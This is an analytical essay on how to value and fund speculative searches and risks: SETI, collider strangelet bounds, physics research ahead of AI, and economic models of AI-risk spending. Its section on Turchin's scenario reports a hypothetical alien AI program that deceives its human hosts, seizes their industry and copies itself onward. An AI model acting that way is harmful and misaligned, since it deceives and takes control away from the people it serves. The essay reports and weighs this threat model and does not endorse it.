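Breakthrough Listen's first decade ended without a detection. Supercluster's *What Has SETI’s Breakthrough Listen Achieved After 10 Years?* (November 2026) describes a programme still running on ten telescopes across four continents. Inside Philanthropy's *No Aliens Yet, but Breakthrough Listen is Still Fascinating Philanthropy* quotes Milner as saying from the start that it "can go on forever". Much of the work is now cheap. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) describes equipment that copies data from the MeerKAT array in South Africa while other astronomers use it, adding about 29,000 stars a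 month to the search.

Federal money has been slower to return. In 2018 a House bill recommended $10 million a year for two years, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *After 25 years, will Congress revive NASA’s Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI)?* (2018). Lingam and Loeb's formula happened to produce the same sum. A NASA official said that year that SETI projects were not necessarily off-limits any more, and the agency has since funded a catalogue of industrial gases that might appear in a planet's atmosphere. But in 2023 Cooper and colleagues found that the SETI division was the only one of the SETI Institute's six research divisions without access to federal funds.

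### The biologists' objection

Some scientists opposed the search on scientific grounds. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued in *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* (1964) that humans resulted from a very long chain of particular mutations and environments. A different event at any point would have changed the outcome, so evolution on another planet would almost certainly not produce humans again. Simpson called the search for life in space a gamble at the most adverse odds in history and thought that biologists had better uses for the money on Earth.

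Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist, made a similar argument with numbers in a 1995 debate with Sagan. He argued that perhaps 50 billion species have lived on Earth, and only one developed the intelligence needed for a civilisation. Of the twenty or so civilisations that followed, only one built radio transmitters. Mayr accepted that simple life might exist elsewhere, and directed his objection at SETI.

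Sagan replied that there may be many evolutionary paths to intelligence besides the human one, and that even if each is unlikely, the chance that a planet takes one of them could be substantial. This is a good answer to Simpson, whose argument is strongest against creatures that closely resemble humans. A radio search doesn't require the sender to resemble us.

Mayr's figure of one in 50 billion is also the wrong quantity for the Drake equation, because it is a fraction of species and the equation uses the fraction of life-bearing planets that produce intelligence. If each species has that chance of developing intelligence, a planet with 50 billion species would produce about one intelligent species on average. Earth's single success is poor evidence either way, because without it nobody would be here to make the estimate.

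Sagan also replied that only a search could settle the matter. In 1982 he published a petition in *Science* against letting arguments from first principles replace an observing programme. Stephen Jay Gould signed it, although he was as impressed as Simpson by the role of chance in evolution. A scientist could therefore accept much of the biologists' case and still support SETI, because a low probability of success doesn't rule out a search that costs little.

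Mayr's objection is a respectable reason to fund the search for microbes but not the search for signals. But the attacks by Proxmire, Duncan and Bryan drew on films, flying saucers and Mars, and they show little sign that evolutionary biology decided the matter.

### The comparison with dark matter

Supporters of SETI often point out that physicists get public money to look for things that may not exist. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (Wright and Oman-Reagan, 2017) gives the most detailed version of this argument. Galaxies move as though they contain far more matter than astronomers can see. Many physicists think the missing matter is a new kind of particle, and some of them have built detectors deep underground to catch one striking an atomic nucleus.

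Such an experiment resembles SETI. Physicists guess how the particle might interact with ordinary matter and then look for the effect, much as SETI researchers guess how aliens might use radio and then listen. Success would be a historic discovery in either case. But the particle might not exist or might not interact with ordinary matter at all, just as aliens might be absent or undetectable. In any of these cases, a search can only set upper limits, however long it runs. Wright and Oman-Reagan conclude that the difference in funding comes from how people see the two subjects, and that neither search is inherently more plausible or rigorous.

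SETI had almost no federal support for decades, while a single modern dark matter detector such as LUX-ZEPLIN in South Dakota costs tens of millions of dollars, most of it public money.

They concede that the analogy is imperfect because there is observational evidence for dark matter and none for intelligent aliens, but this difference matters more than they allow. The motions of stars and galaxies show that something is missing from physics, whether it is a particle or a better theory of gravity. A funder of dark matter research can therefore be nearly certain that there is something to explain and has to guess only whether this kind of detector can find it, while a funder of SETI must also guess whether intelligent aliens exist.

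Gravity also makes the null results more informative. The motions of nearby stars imply that each cubic centimetre of space near the Sun contains about a third of a proton's mass in dark matter. For a particle of any given mass, physicists can work out how many pass through the detector each second. If they detect no collisions with nuclei, they can set an upper limit on how strongly the particle interacts. Astronomers have no such figure for the density of alien transmitters, so hearing nothing could mean that transmitters are rare, faint, pointed away from Earth or broadcasting at another frequency.

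Wright and Oman-Reagan also quote the astrobiologists Chyba and Hand, who list other things scientists looked for before knowing whether they existed, including black holes, the Higgs boson and proton decay. Scientists have since found the first two, but nobody has seen a proton decay. So funders don't require proof that something exists before they pay for a search. But in all three cases researchers had an established or well-developed theory from which they could work out roughly what to look for, and SETI has never had one.

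### How much ridicule explains

The search for alien microbes is a better test than dark matter of whether ridicule explains SETI's loss of funding. Like SETI, it has no independent evidence that its target exists, yet astrobiology is one of NASA's main research priorities. Wright and Oman-Reagan see no scientific reason to look only for unintelligent life when intelligent life may be much easier to find. Mayr's objection is a scientific reason, though a disputed one, so their claim is a little too strong. Still, it's hard to believe that a dispute among biologists alone reduced one programme to almost nothing while the other grew.

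Money was also short in 1993. In the same autumn, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas that few members thought ridiculous. The American Institute of Physics recorded that Representative Sherwood Boehlert, a leader of the effort to cancel it, called it "good science" that was not affordable. Cost was a real reason to cancel the collider, whose estimated cost had passed $10 billion, but it is a poor explanation for cutting a programme that cost $12 million a year. The deficit probably created pressure to cut something, and ridicule made SETI an easy choice.

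Ridicule explains less of what has happened since 2015. Wright and Oman-Reagan quote a NASA planning document from that year which describes radio SETI as "currently well-funded by private sources". This is a sensible consideration for any funder, because public money adds less when a donor is already paying for the same work. It may also have been a convenient excuse. (Breakthrough Listen partly funded Wright and Oman-Reagan's paper, so they are not disinterested.)

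The same paper says that the giggle factor has hurt research on asteroid impacts and space settlement. It doesn't say this about AI risk, and even lists "tyrannical runaway artificial intelligences" with supervillains among the fanciful ideas that surround plans for Mars. Charbonneau (2024), in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, comes closer to a parallel. At a conference in 1971, SETI scientists discussed whether AI might destroy the world, and the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky had warned in 1965 that creating artificial beings might be fatal to a civilisation. Charbonneau argues that anxieties about new technologies often have good reasons behind them, though some people are tempted to dismiss such worries as a fear of technology. Charbonneau also thinks that SETI scientists projected their fears about Earth onto the sky. People laughed at both SETI and AI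 risk, but we can infer very little from that about the probability of either.

### What the silence has established

Breakthrough Listen's most promising signal, BLC1, appeared to come from the direction of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. MacMahon and Czech write that it was the first to pass every filter the team had at the time. The team then found similar signals while the telescope was pointing elsewhere, which meant the source was human.

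Even a long run of results like this is weak evidence that nobody is there, because searches have covered so few of the possible signals. In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (2018), Wright, Kanodia and Lubar defined a "haystack" with eight dimensions, including a transmitter's position, power, frequency, bandwidth and how often it repeats. They calculated that several large radio searches had together covered about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of it, roughly the ratio of a large hot tub's volume to that of all the Earth's oceans.

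If *n* transmitters are scattered at random in this haystack and astronomers have searched a fraction *f* of it, they should have found *nf* transmitters on average. As with the surveys of stars, the chance of finding none falls to 5% when *nf* is about 3, which here means an *n* of 5 × 10¹⁷. Finding none would therefore be surprising only if there were about five million transmitters for every star in the galaxy. Someone who gave even odds that a single transmitter exists before the search should still give almost exactly even odds.

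Searches support stronger conclusions about narrower claims. Margot's limit of about 1 star in 16,000 rules out very powerful beacons, always pointed at Earth, around one in every thousand stars. Wright and colleagues' much smaller figure covers faint and intermittent transmitters over a huge range of frequencies, most of which is still unexplored.

The fraction is awkward for SETI's supporters as well as its critics. If transmitters were scattered at random, a search ten times as large would cover 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the haystack and would still have almost no chance of finding one. The case for spending more therefore depends on aliens choosing places and frequencies that humans can guess, as Cocconi and Morrison hoped. But the more confident someone is of those guesses, the more the silence so far should count against the existence of senders. Supporters therefore can't consistently dismiss the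 silence because the search has barely begun while asking for money because it is well aimed.

### A message that does harm

Funders who value SETI have usually assumed that success would be good. Turchin's *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* describes how success could lead to human extinction through listening alone, even if no one on Earth replies.

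In Turchin's scenario, a distant civilisation builds a beacon that astronomers are bound to notice. A weaker signal beside it carries pictures that teach the receivers a set of symbols for electronic parts. The symbols describe a simple computer, and the rest of the message is a program to run on it and a promised reward for doing so, such as a cure for all diseases or power over rival countries. Many groups can receive the signal, so even if most are careful, someone eventually runs the program. The program is an AI that deceives its hosts, takes control of their industry and uses the solar system's matter to send the same message onwards.

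Turchin argues that hostile messages could be common even if hostile civilisations are rare. Humanity uses about a hundred-millionth of its resources to send messages to aliens, while an AI built to copy itself might use a tenth or more. One civilisation taken over by such an AI would then send as many signals as ten million civilisations like ours.

In an online comment, Turchin put the total risk of human extinction from this cause at 1%. He is more cautious in the paper, where he calls the necessary combinations of conditions "not very probable" and says the risk may be minor. A powerful AI would have to fit into a program small enough to transmit, and civilisations would have to be close enough to send a large amount of data but too far apart to travel easily. The model also works best if most civilisations at humanity's stage die out, because otherwise they would become senders themselves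 and fill space.

A 1% risk is hard to reconcile with what is known about SETI's chances. A message can kill people only if someone finds it, so the chance of finding one must be at least 1%, and higher if some messages are harmless. In Lingam and Loeb's model, the expected number of signals is 0.01 even if there is life around every star. Their model covers one galaxy and narrow beams, whereas Turchin imagines beacons visible from other galaxies. But the 1% would then depend on engineering on a scale that astronomers have never observed. Turchin's example is a civilisation that dims selected stars in its galaxy to draw a picture, with each star carrying one bit. A billion stars would carry an eighth of the gigabyte Turchin hopes to send.

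Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in an online discussion that an advanced AI would not need trickery, because it could send out self-copying probes at almost the speed of light, and they would arrive shortly after any message. Turchin replies in an earlier draft of the paper, *The Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI Code During SETI*, that nobody knows the practical limits on space travel, and that the objection would rule out all SETI, not only the dangerous kind. That is true, but it doesn't defend the risk estimate, because if Yudkowsky is right, SETI is safe as well as useless.

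Under the selection argument, hostile messages compete to infect as many civilisations as possible, so the winners should be loud and easy to find. But Turchin acknowledges that astronomers see no such messages.

The chance that anyone is transmitting affects the benefits and the harms of SETI equally, so it drops out of the question of whether a find would be good on balance. What remains is the chance *h* that a discovered message causes extinction, the loss *D* if it does, and the benefit *G* if it doesn't. A find is bad on average when

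$$h \times D > (1-h) \times G$$

If extinction would be 10,000 times as bad as a harmless discovery would be good, an *h* of just over 1 in 10,000 is enough for the expected harm to outweigh the expected benefit. A funder can't dismiss the scenario just because it's unlikely, but can do a lot to lower *h*. Turchin suggests keeping the source and content of a message secret and never running a program from it. Under the protocol Turchin quotes, scientists should publicise a confirmed detection promptly and openly, which is close to the opposite.

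Turchin also suggests postponing SETI until humanity has built its own superintelligent AI, which might recognise an attack. Cutting SETI's budget would offer less protection than this suggests, because Turchin expects ordinary astronomers, rather than SETI researchers, to notice a beacon in another galaxy. If humanity's prospects were bad enough, running a program sent by aliens could be the better gamble. Turchin gives the example of a civilisation with a 1% chance of survival that receives a message with even odds of saving or destroying it. Running the program would raise the civilisation's chance of survival to 50%, provided that someone could know the odds.

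## Particle colliders and new physics: multiplying a small probability by a large stake

Physicists have also had to answer the fear that an experiment could destroy humanity. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people worried that it might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, describes how the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to allay this fear in a reply printed in *Scientific American*, but seems to have set off another by mentioning strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves.

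### Killer strangelets

Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Identical quarks cannot share a state, so packing many together forces some of them into high-energy states. Adding a third kind, the strange quark, makes more low-energy states available, so matter with all three kinds might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet is a small lump of such matter.

The danger from a strangelet depends on its electric charge. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei, gather a cloud of electrons and behave like an unusual atom. A negative one would attract and absorb a nucleus, which would briefly make it positive. If strange matter is most stable with a negative charge, the strangelet would then capture electrons until it was negative again and could absorb another nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*,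 calculated that the growing strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram. The planet might end up as a ball about 100 metres in radius.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to assess the danger. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* lists four conditions that would all have to hold for a disaster. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, lumps small enough for a collision to produce (strangelets) must last long enough to come to rest, their stable form must be negatively charged, and the collider must be able to make one. The reviewers thought all four unlikely, especially the last two. Strangelets are cold and dense, so making one in a hot collision would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. For one representative strangelet, they estimated a yield of one per 10⁴⁶ collisions.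 RHIC was due to produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of making even one would be about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

Physicists cannot calculate the properties of strange matter reliably, however, so they also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays include iron and heavier nuclei, and they have struck the Moon's iron-bearing surface for about 5 billion years without turning it into strange matter. If *N* of those collisions were equivalent to RHIC's, the chance of disaster per collision is probably no more than about 1/*N*, and the chance over RHIC's lifetime is

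$$p < \frac{2 \times 10^{11}}{N}$$

The value of *N* depends on which natural collisions count as equivalent:

| Lunar collisions that count | Effective number *N* | Bound on disaster in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at lower energies than RHIC's | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Nuclei about as heavy as gold on iron, at lower energies | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
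| Nuclei about as heavy as gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | none |

These values of *N* allow for strangelets that would break up before coming to rest. Jaffe and colleagues took the first row most seriously because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies, but the case closest to RHIC gives no protection.

Dar and colleagues distrusted the lunar argument for another reason. A strangelet made by a fast cosmic ray hitting the Moon might keep moving fast and shatter, whereas one made in RHIC's head-on collisions could be almost at rest. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into gas clouds, end up inside new stars and blow them apart. Astronomers see only about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so the chance of producing a strangelet is at most 10⁻¹⁹ per collision,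 or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years of running RHIC.

Adrian Kent (2000) pointed out in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that this argument also has gaps. A strangelet with a lifetime of one second could start consuming the Earth, but one made in space would decay long before it reached a star. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that none of the limits inferred from nature hold if one makes the worst assumption at every step. They thought such assumptions were contrived and relied on theory instead.

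### Expected deaths

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, converted the bounds into expected deaths. With 6 billion people on Earth, a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ allows up to 120 expected deaths, and a bound of 10⁻⁵ allows 60,000. No government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 bystanders, so the smaller bound is not enough on its own to show that RHIC was safe. The figures are far larger if future generations are counted. If a steady population of 10 billion could live on Earth for another billion years, destroying the planet would mean the loss of about 10¹⁷ lives, and even the smaller bound would allow 2 billion expected deaths.

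*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (Kent, 2026) describes the dispute using a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and about 100,000 expected deaths. Kent's own 2015 correction had halved that bound to 10⁻⁵, but the objection is equally strong with either number.

Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. This is a poor reply because expected deaths are a standard measure in risk analysis. A better reply is that the bound was an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. The Moon's survival is compatible with zero risk, and theory suggested that the risk was zero or very close to it. Kent agreed, and objected only to the claim that the bounds alone were reassuring.

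Dar and colleagues wrongly claimed that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. At their own bound, one killer strangelet would be expected in that time, which means a 63% chance of at least one. The Brookhaven reviewers at first described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they removed the phrase and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

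Kent proposed a limit based on British policy on nuclear waste, which did not accept a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Because destroying the Earth would kill everyone, keeping expected deaths at the same level gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* lists this alongside limits from other fields. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly would have stopped work if the chance of the bomb destroying the Earth had exceeded three in a million. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his limit for AI "might be as high as" 2%, if the reward were answers to humanity's greatest questions.

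| Source of the limit | Risk | Expected deaths among people alive at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, on AI | 0.02 | 160 million |
| Compton, on the first atomic bomb | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 7,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, on ten years of RHIC | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Kent, on one year of a collider | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000006 |

The limits vary partly because the benefits differed. Compton feared a Nazi victory, while RHIC offered knowledge about quarks. Still, the highest limit is 20 trillion times the lowest, so there was nothing close to an agreed standard. AI researchers' median estimate of 5% for human extinction or something similar is higher than every limit in the table.

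### When the safety argument may be wrong

Kent's calculation takes the bounds at face value. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a very small probability is no more reliable than the argument behind it. Suppose a report concludes that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster. Strictly, that is the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. Call that chance *r*, and let *q* be the chance that the argument is flawed and *d* the chance of disaster if it is. Then

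$$\text{total risk} = r\,(1 - q) + d\,q$$

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 if it is, the total is

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

The risk is a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Lowering the report's estimate to one in a trillion would leave the total risk almost unchanged. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist, had said in a talk that the probability of a black-hole disaster there was below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to support that number.

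Flaws are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in top journals. The supernova argument for RHIC has about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

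After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year. The safety argument was flawed, but repairing it did not make the experiment look more dangerous. This matters because the result depends heavily on *d*, the chance of disaster if the argument fails. That chance should be roughly what a person would have estimated without the argument. If *d* is one in a million, the total in the example is only 2 × 10⁻⁹.

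Ord and colleagues think we have very little idea how likely disaster is if a safety case is flawed. For the LHC, they suppose that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety case has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they consider it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

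Even if the lunar argument fails, a strangelet risk well below 0.15% seems reasonable. A mistake in the calculation about the Moon would not make strange matter stable, give it a negative charge or help a collider produce it. A catastrophe would still require all three, and physicists have separate reasons to doubt each one. However, a deeper error in the theory of quarks could undermine several of those reasons at once.

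A commentary in Physics World goes further and calls the appeal to "unknown unknowns" a fallacy, because it treats a lack of evidence as evidence of danger. Ord and colleagues answer one version of this objection, that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil. They reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it is just as likely to be fatal and the two risks cancel. Colliders are different because somebody had described a mechanism by which they could destroy the world.

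The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) combines arguments in this way. Microscopic black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have collected inside the Earth and the Sun without visible effect. Neutral ones that grew quickly would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. For strangelets, the review also uses measurements from RHIC, where the mix of particles matched a temperature of 1.6 trillion degrees, far too hot for most strangelets to hold together.

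RHIC's uneventful operation is much weaker evidence than those measurements. If the risk of disaster had been 1 in 100,000, the collider would still have run without incident 99,999 times out of 100,000.

The correction for flawed arguments hardly affects typical estimates for AI catastrophe, because it matters only when the original number is extreme. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, also stresses that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The correction might raise an estimate of 10% to 10.001%. When an estimate is close to 100%, though, the correction lowers it. Suppose an argument persuades someone that AI is 99% likely to kill everyone. If they think there is a one in five chance that the argument is flawed, and would put the risk at 5% without it, their credence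 should be about 80%.

### Finding new physics before AI does

One counterargument Kent considered in 2003 was that an experiment with a tiny chance of disaster may also have a tiny chance of leading to a discovery that saves many lives. In his 2026 paper, he again multiplies probability by impact, this time to argue for more research.

Kent assumes that humans may have about 30 years left, or fewer, to direct fundamental physics before AI takes over. A discovery in that time will have a lasting effect on human welfare only if it changes AI itself. New elementary particles are unlikely to do so, but a better way of processing information could. Kent thinks quantum theory may be incomplete because it doesn't clearly specify what happens in a measurement, nobody has shown that it applies to gravity, and it leaves consciousness unexplained. Many modified versions of the theory would permit computers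 more powerful than quantum computers, and perhaps much stronger machine learning. He would prefer humans to find such physics while they can still shape AI's values, rather than leave the discovery to an AI that is redesigning itself.

Kent then gives his own credences:

| Hypothesis | Kent's credence |
|---|---|
| Laws that steer the universe along certain paths | 0.25 |
| Gravity is not quantum | 0.25 |
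| Measurements beyond those quantum theory allows | 0.1 |
| Such measurements give much more powerful computing in theory | 0.04 |
| They do so in the medium term | 0.01 |
| New physical laws connected with consciousness | 0.2 |
| Such laws give much more powerful computing in theory | 0.12 |
| They do so in the medium term | 0.01 |

He argues that even credences a thousand times smaller would give a very large product of probability and impact and would justify research programmes, provided that the problem of Pascal's mugging does not require drastically reducing the impact.

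In the collider dispute, Kent only needed the multiplication to show that a safety case was incomplete, so an upper bound on the risk was enough. Using it to argue for research money is harder, because the applicant has to show that one programme is better than its rivals, and this requires an estimate of what the money would achieve.

The credences come from one physicist, Kent, who expects many readers to find them high. He defends them by noting that thoughtful physicists disagree about quantum measurement and consciousness, and that scientists have usually been overconfident in the theories of their day. Those are good reasons to avoid a credence of zero, but they don't support any particular number. His figures also imply a 60% chance that new laws connected with consciousness, if they exist, allow much more powerful computing in theory, but he doesn't show how he arrived at that. Kent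 has bet the physicist Renato Renner one case of wine against 100 that physics will go beyond standard quantum measurement theory by 2040. Those stakes make sense if Kent's probability is above about 1% and Renner's is below it, so the bet confirms that experts disagree but gives little support to a figure as high as 0.1.

In a footnote, Kent compares his numbers with Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk. He writes that Ord put the risk from nuclear war or climate change over the next century at 10⁻² and didn't mean this as a reason to spend little on either. But Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives about 1 in 1,000 for each, so Kent's figure is five to ten times too high, depending on whether he meant the two risks together or separately. Kent's point still holds, since Ord thought that even these smaller risks deserved large resources. But the comparison is uneven, because Ord's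 figures are probabilities of an existential catastrophe, while Kent's 0.01 is the probability of a new technology that might affect whether one happens.

A larger gap is that Kent never estimates how much funding would raise the chance of success, which is *s* − *s*₀ in the value-per-dollar formula. His credences supply only *P*. Funding succeeds here only if it causes humans to find the new physics before AI does, and the future goes better as a result. If a funded programme has a 1% chance of changing who makes the discovery, and this has a 10% chance of affecting how AI turns out, Kent's 0.01 falls to one in 100,000. With credences a thousand times smaller, it falls to one in 100 million. A short deadline makes the research more urgent, but it also lowers the chance that humans make the discovery first.

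The effect could even be negative. If human physicists discovered a route to much stronger machine learning, AI companies could use it too, and the world might have less time to make AI safe. Kent's case depends on humans being able to steer AI well during that period, and he acknowledges that expert opinion on this "ranges from hubris to despair".

Kent calls the paper a manifesto for a research programme and lists most of these questions himself. He also asks for a survey of other hypotheses whose probability times impact is as high or higher. AI safety research is an obvious rival. The main stake is the same for both, how the development of AI turns out, so the impact cancels, much as the origin of life did in Lingam and Loeb's ratio, and only the probabilities and the effects of funding remain. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% and the chance of the new computing technology is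 1%, then at equal cost physics research would need to be five times as likely as safety research to change the outcome, assuming in each case that the relevant scenario is real. If Kent's credence is a thousand times too high, it would need to be 5,000 times as likely.

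## Asteroid defence as a yardstick for spending on AI risk

The Brookhaven reviewers declined to say how many expected deaths would be acceptable, but governments put a price on expected deaths whenever they decide whether a crash barrier is worth building. This price, called the value of a statistical life, is the amount a government will spend to prevent one expected death. The economist Charles Jones used it to work out a budget for reducing AI risk. In reply, the economist Judith Chevalier looked at what governments actually pay to avert asteroid impacts and arrived at a price per life a tenth as high.

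### From the price of a life to a share of GDP

Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, mainly using the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. Suppose workers want another $1,000 a year to accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Ten thousand of them would together receive an extra $10 million, and one more of them would be expected to die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

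Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual American GDP per person, which is about $85,000. But income is an annual figure, while the value of a life covers perhaps 40 remaining years, so Jones spreads the payment out. If the danger will come once in the next 10 to 20 years, people might give up 5–10% of their income each year to avoid it, before accounting for how well the spending works.

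The calculation takes the price people will pay to avoid a small risk and applies it to a much larger one. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk may not have $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 risk. The calculation also treats the loss of all human life as the sum of the individual losses. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that this approach has precedents but may not match what societies will pay to avoid extinction.

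Jones supports the large numbers by comparing AI risk to Covid-19. The pandemic had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%, and Americans cut back on work, travel and shopping in response, which cost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as high, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

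The comparison supports a smaller budget than the $10 million price does. Four per cent of GDP is about $3,400 per person. If that bought a 0.3-point cut in the risk of death, Americans paid about $1.1 million per expected life. Scaled up to a 1% risk, it would justify spending 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for ten years. (Covid-19 mostly killed older people, who had fewer years to lose, so a threat to everyone might justify more.)

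### Jones's model

The model is about a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The risk comes once, at the end of a period of *T* years. If society spends a share *s* of GDP in each of those years, the remaining risk is

$$\delta(s) = \delta_0\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi\,(1-\xi)^{sT}\right]$$

- *δ*₀ is the risk with no spending, 1% in the baseline.
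- *φ* is the fraction of the risk that any amount of money could remove, set at one half.
- *ξ* measures effectiveness. It is the fraction of that removable risk which one full year of GDP would eliminate, also set at one half.
- *T* is ten years.

The model gives no weight to future generations. At the baseline it recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

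| Change from the baseline | Recommended share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year of GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, including risks from 0% to 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

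The model recommends spending nothing when even the first dollar is a bad buy. Jones gives an approximate test, in which *W* is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP:

$$\xi \times T \times W < 1$$

A person of 40 would have about 30 years left when the danger arrived. Those years would be worth $7.5 million, or about 120 years of consumption after discounting. Half of a 1% risk to that gives *W* a baseline value of 0.6. The left side of the test is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which is above 1. It would fall below 1 if the risk were 0.1%, or if spending were one-fifth as effective.

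However, the March 2025 version of the model has an accounting problem, because its recommended budget costs more than three times what the reduction in risk is worth. The budget is 15.8% of consumption in each of ten years, or about $88,000 per person on Jones's figure of $56,000 for annual consumption. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $25,000 at $7.5 million per life.

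The discrepancy arises because the model counts ten years of risk reduction from the spending but subtracts only one year of lost consumption. If both cover ten years, *T* drops out of the test and the baseline score falls from 3 to 0.3. Optimal spending in the model is then zero at the baseline and in most of the random runs.

With the costs corrected and everything else at the baseline, spending on AI risk is worthwhile only once the ten-year risk passes about 2.4%, and a 5% risk would justify spending about 8% of GDP a year. AI researchers' median estimate is also 5%, but it isn't limited to the next ten years. Jones's conclusion may still be right, but a 1% risk isn't enough to support it.

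### What governments pay to avert asteroid impacts

Chevalier accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but doubts that the value usually placed on a life predicts what governments will spend. Someone who stays at home in a pandemic mostly protects themselves, and a government that pays for a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first. But a country that prevents human extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Asteroid defence also protects countries that don't pay for it, so she uses it as a test case.

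In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across by 2020, but at first provided little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, when NASA received funding for the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). In 2022 the DART spacecraft hit a harmless asteroid of the size known as a "city-killer" and changed its path.

Chevalier puts the chance of an impact that causes mass casualties in one region at about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the chance of one that might end civilisation at 1 in 700,000. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so she counts 2% of the regional impacts and all of the larger ones:

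$$\frac{1}{20{,}000} \times 0.02 + \frac{1}{700{,}000} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per year}$$

Over ten years the risk is 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. Chevalier guesses that NASA's work has halved it, a cut of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, for what she calls a generous estimate of $3 billion. With 340 million Americans at risk, the cut saves about 4,080 expected lives:

$$\frac{3 \text{ billion dollars}}{1.2 \times 10^{-5} \times 340 \text{ million}} \approx 0.75 \text{ million dollars per life}$$

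This is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

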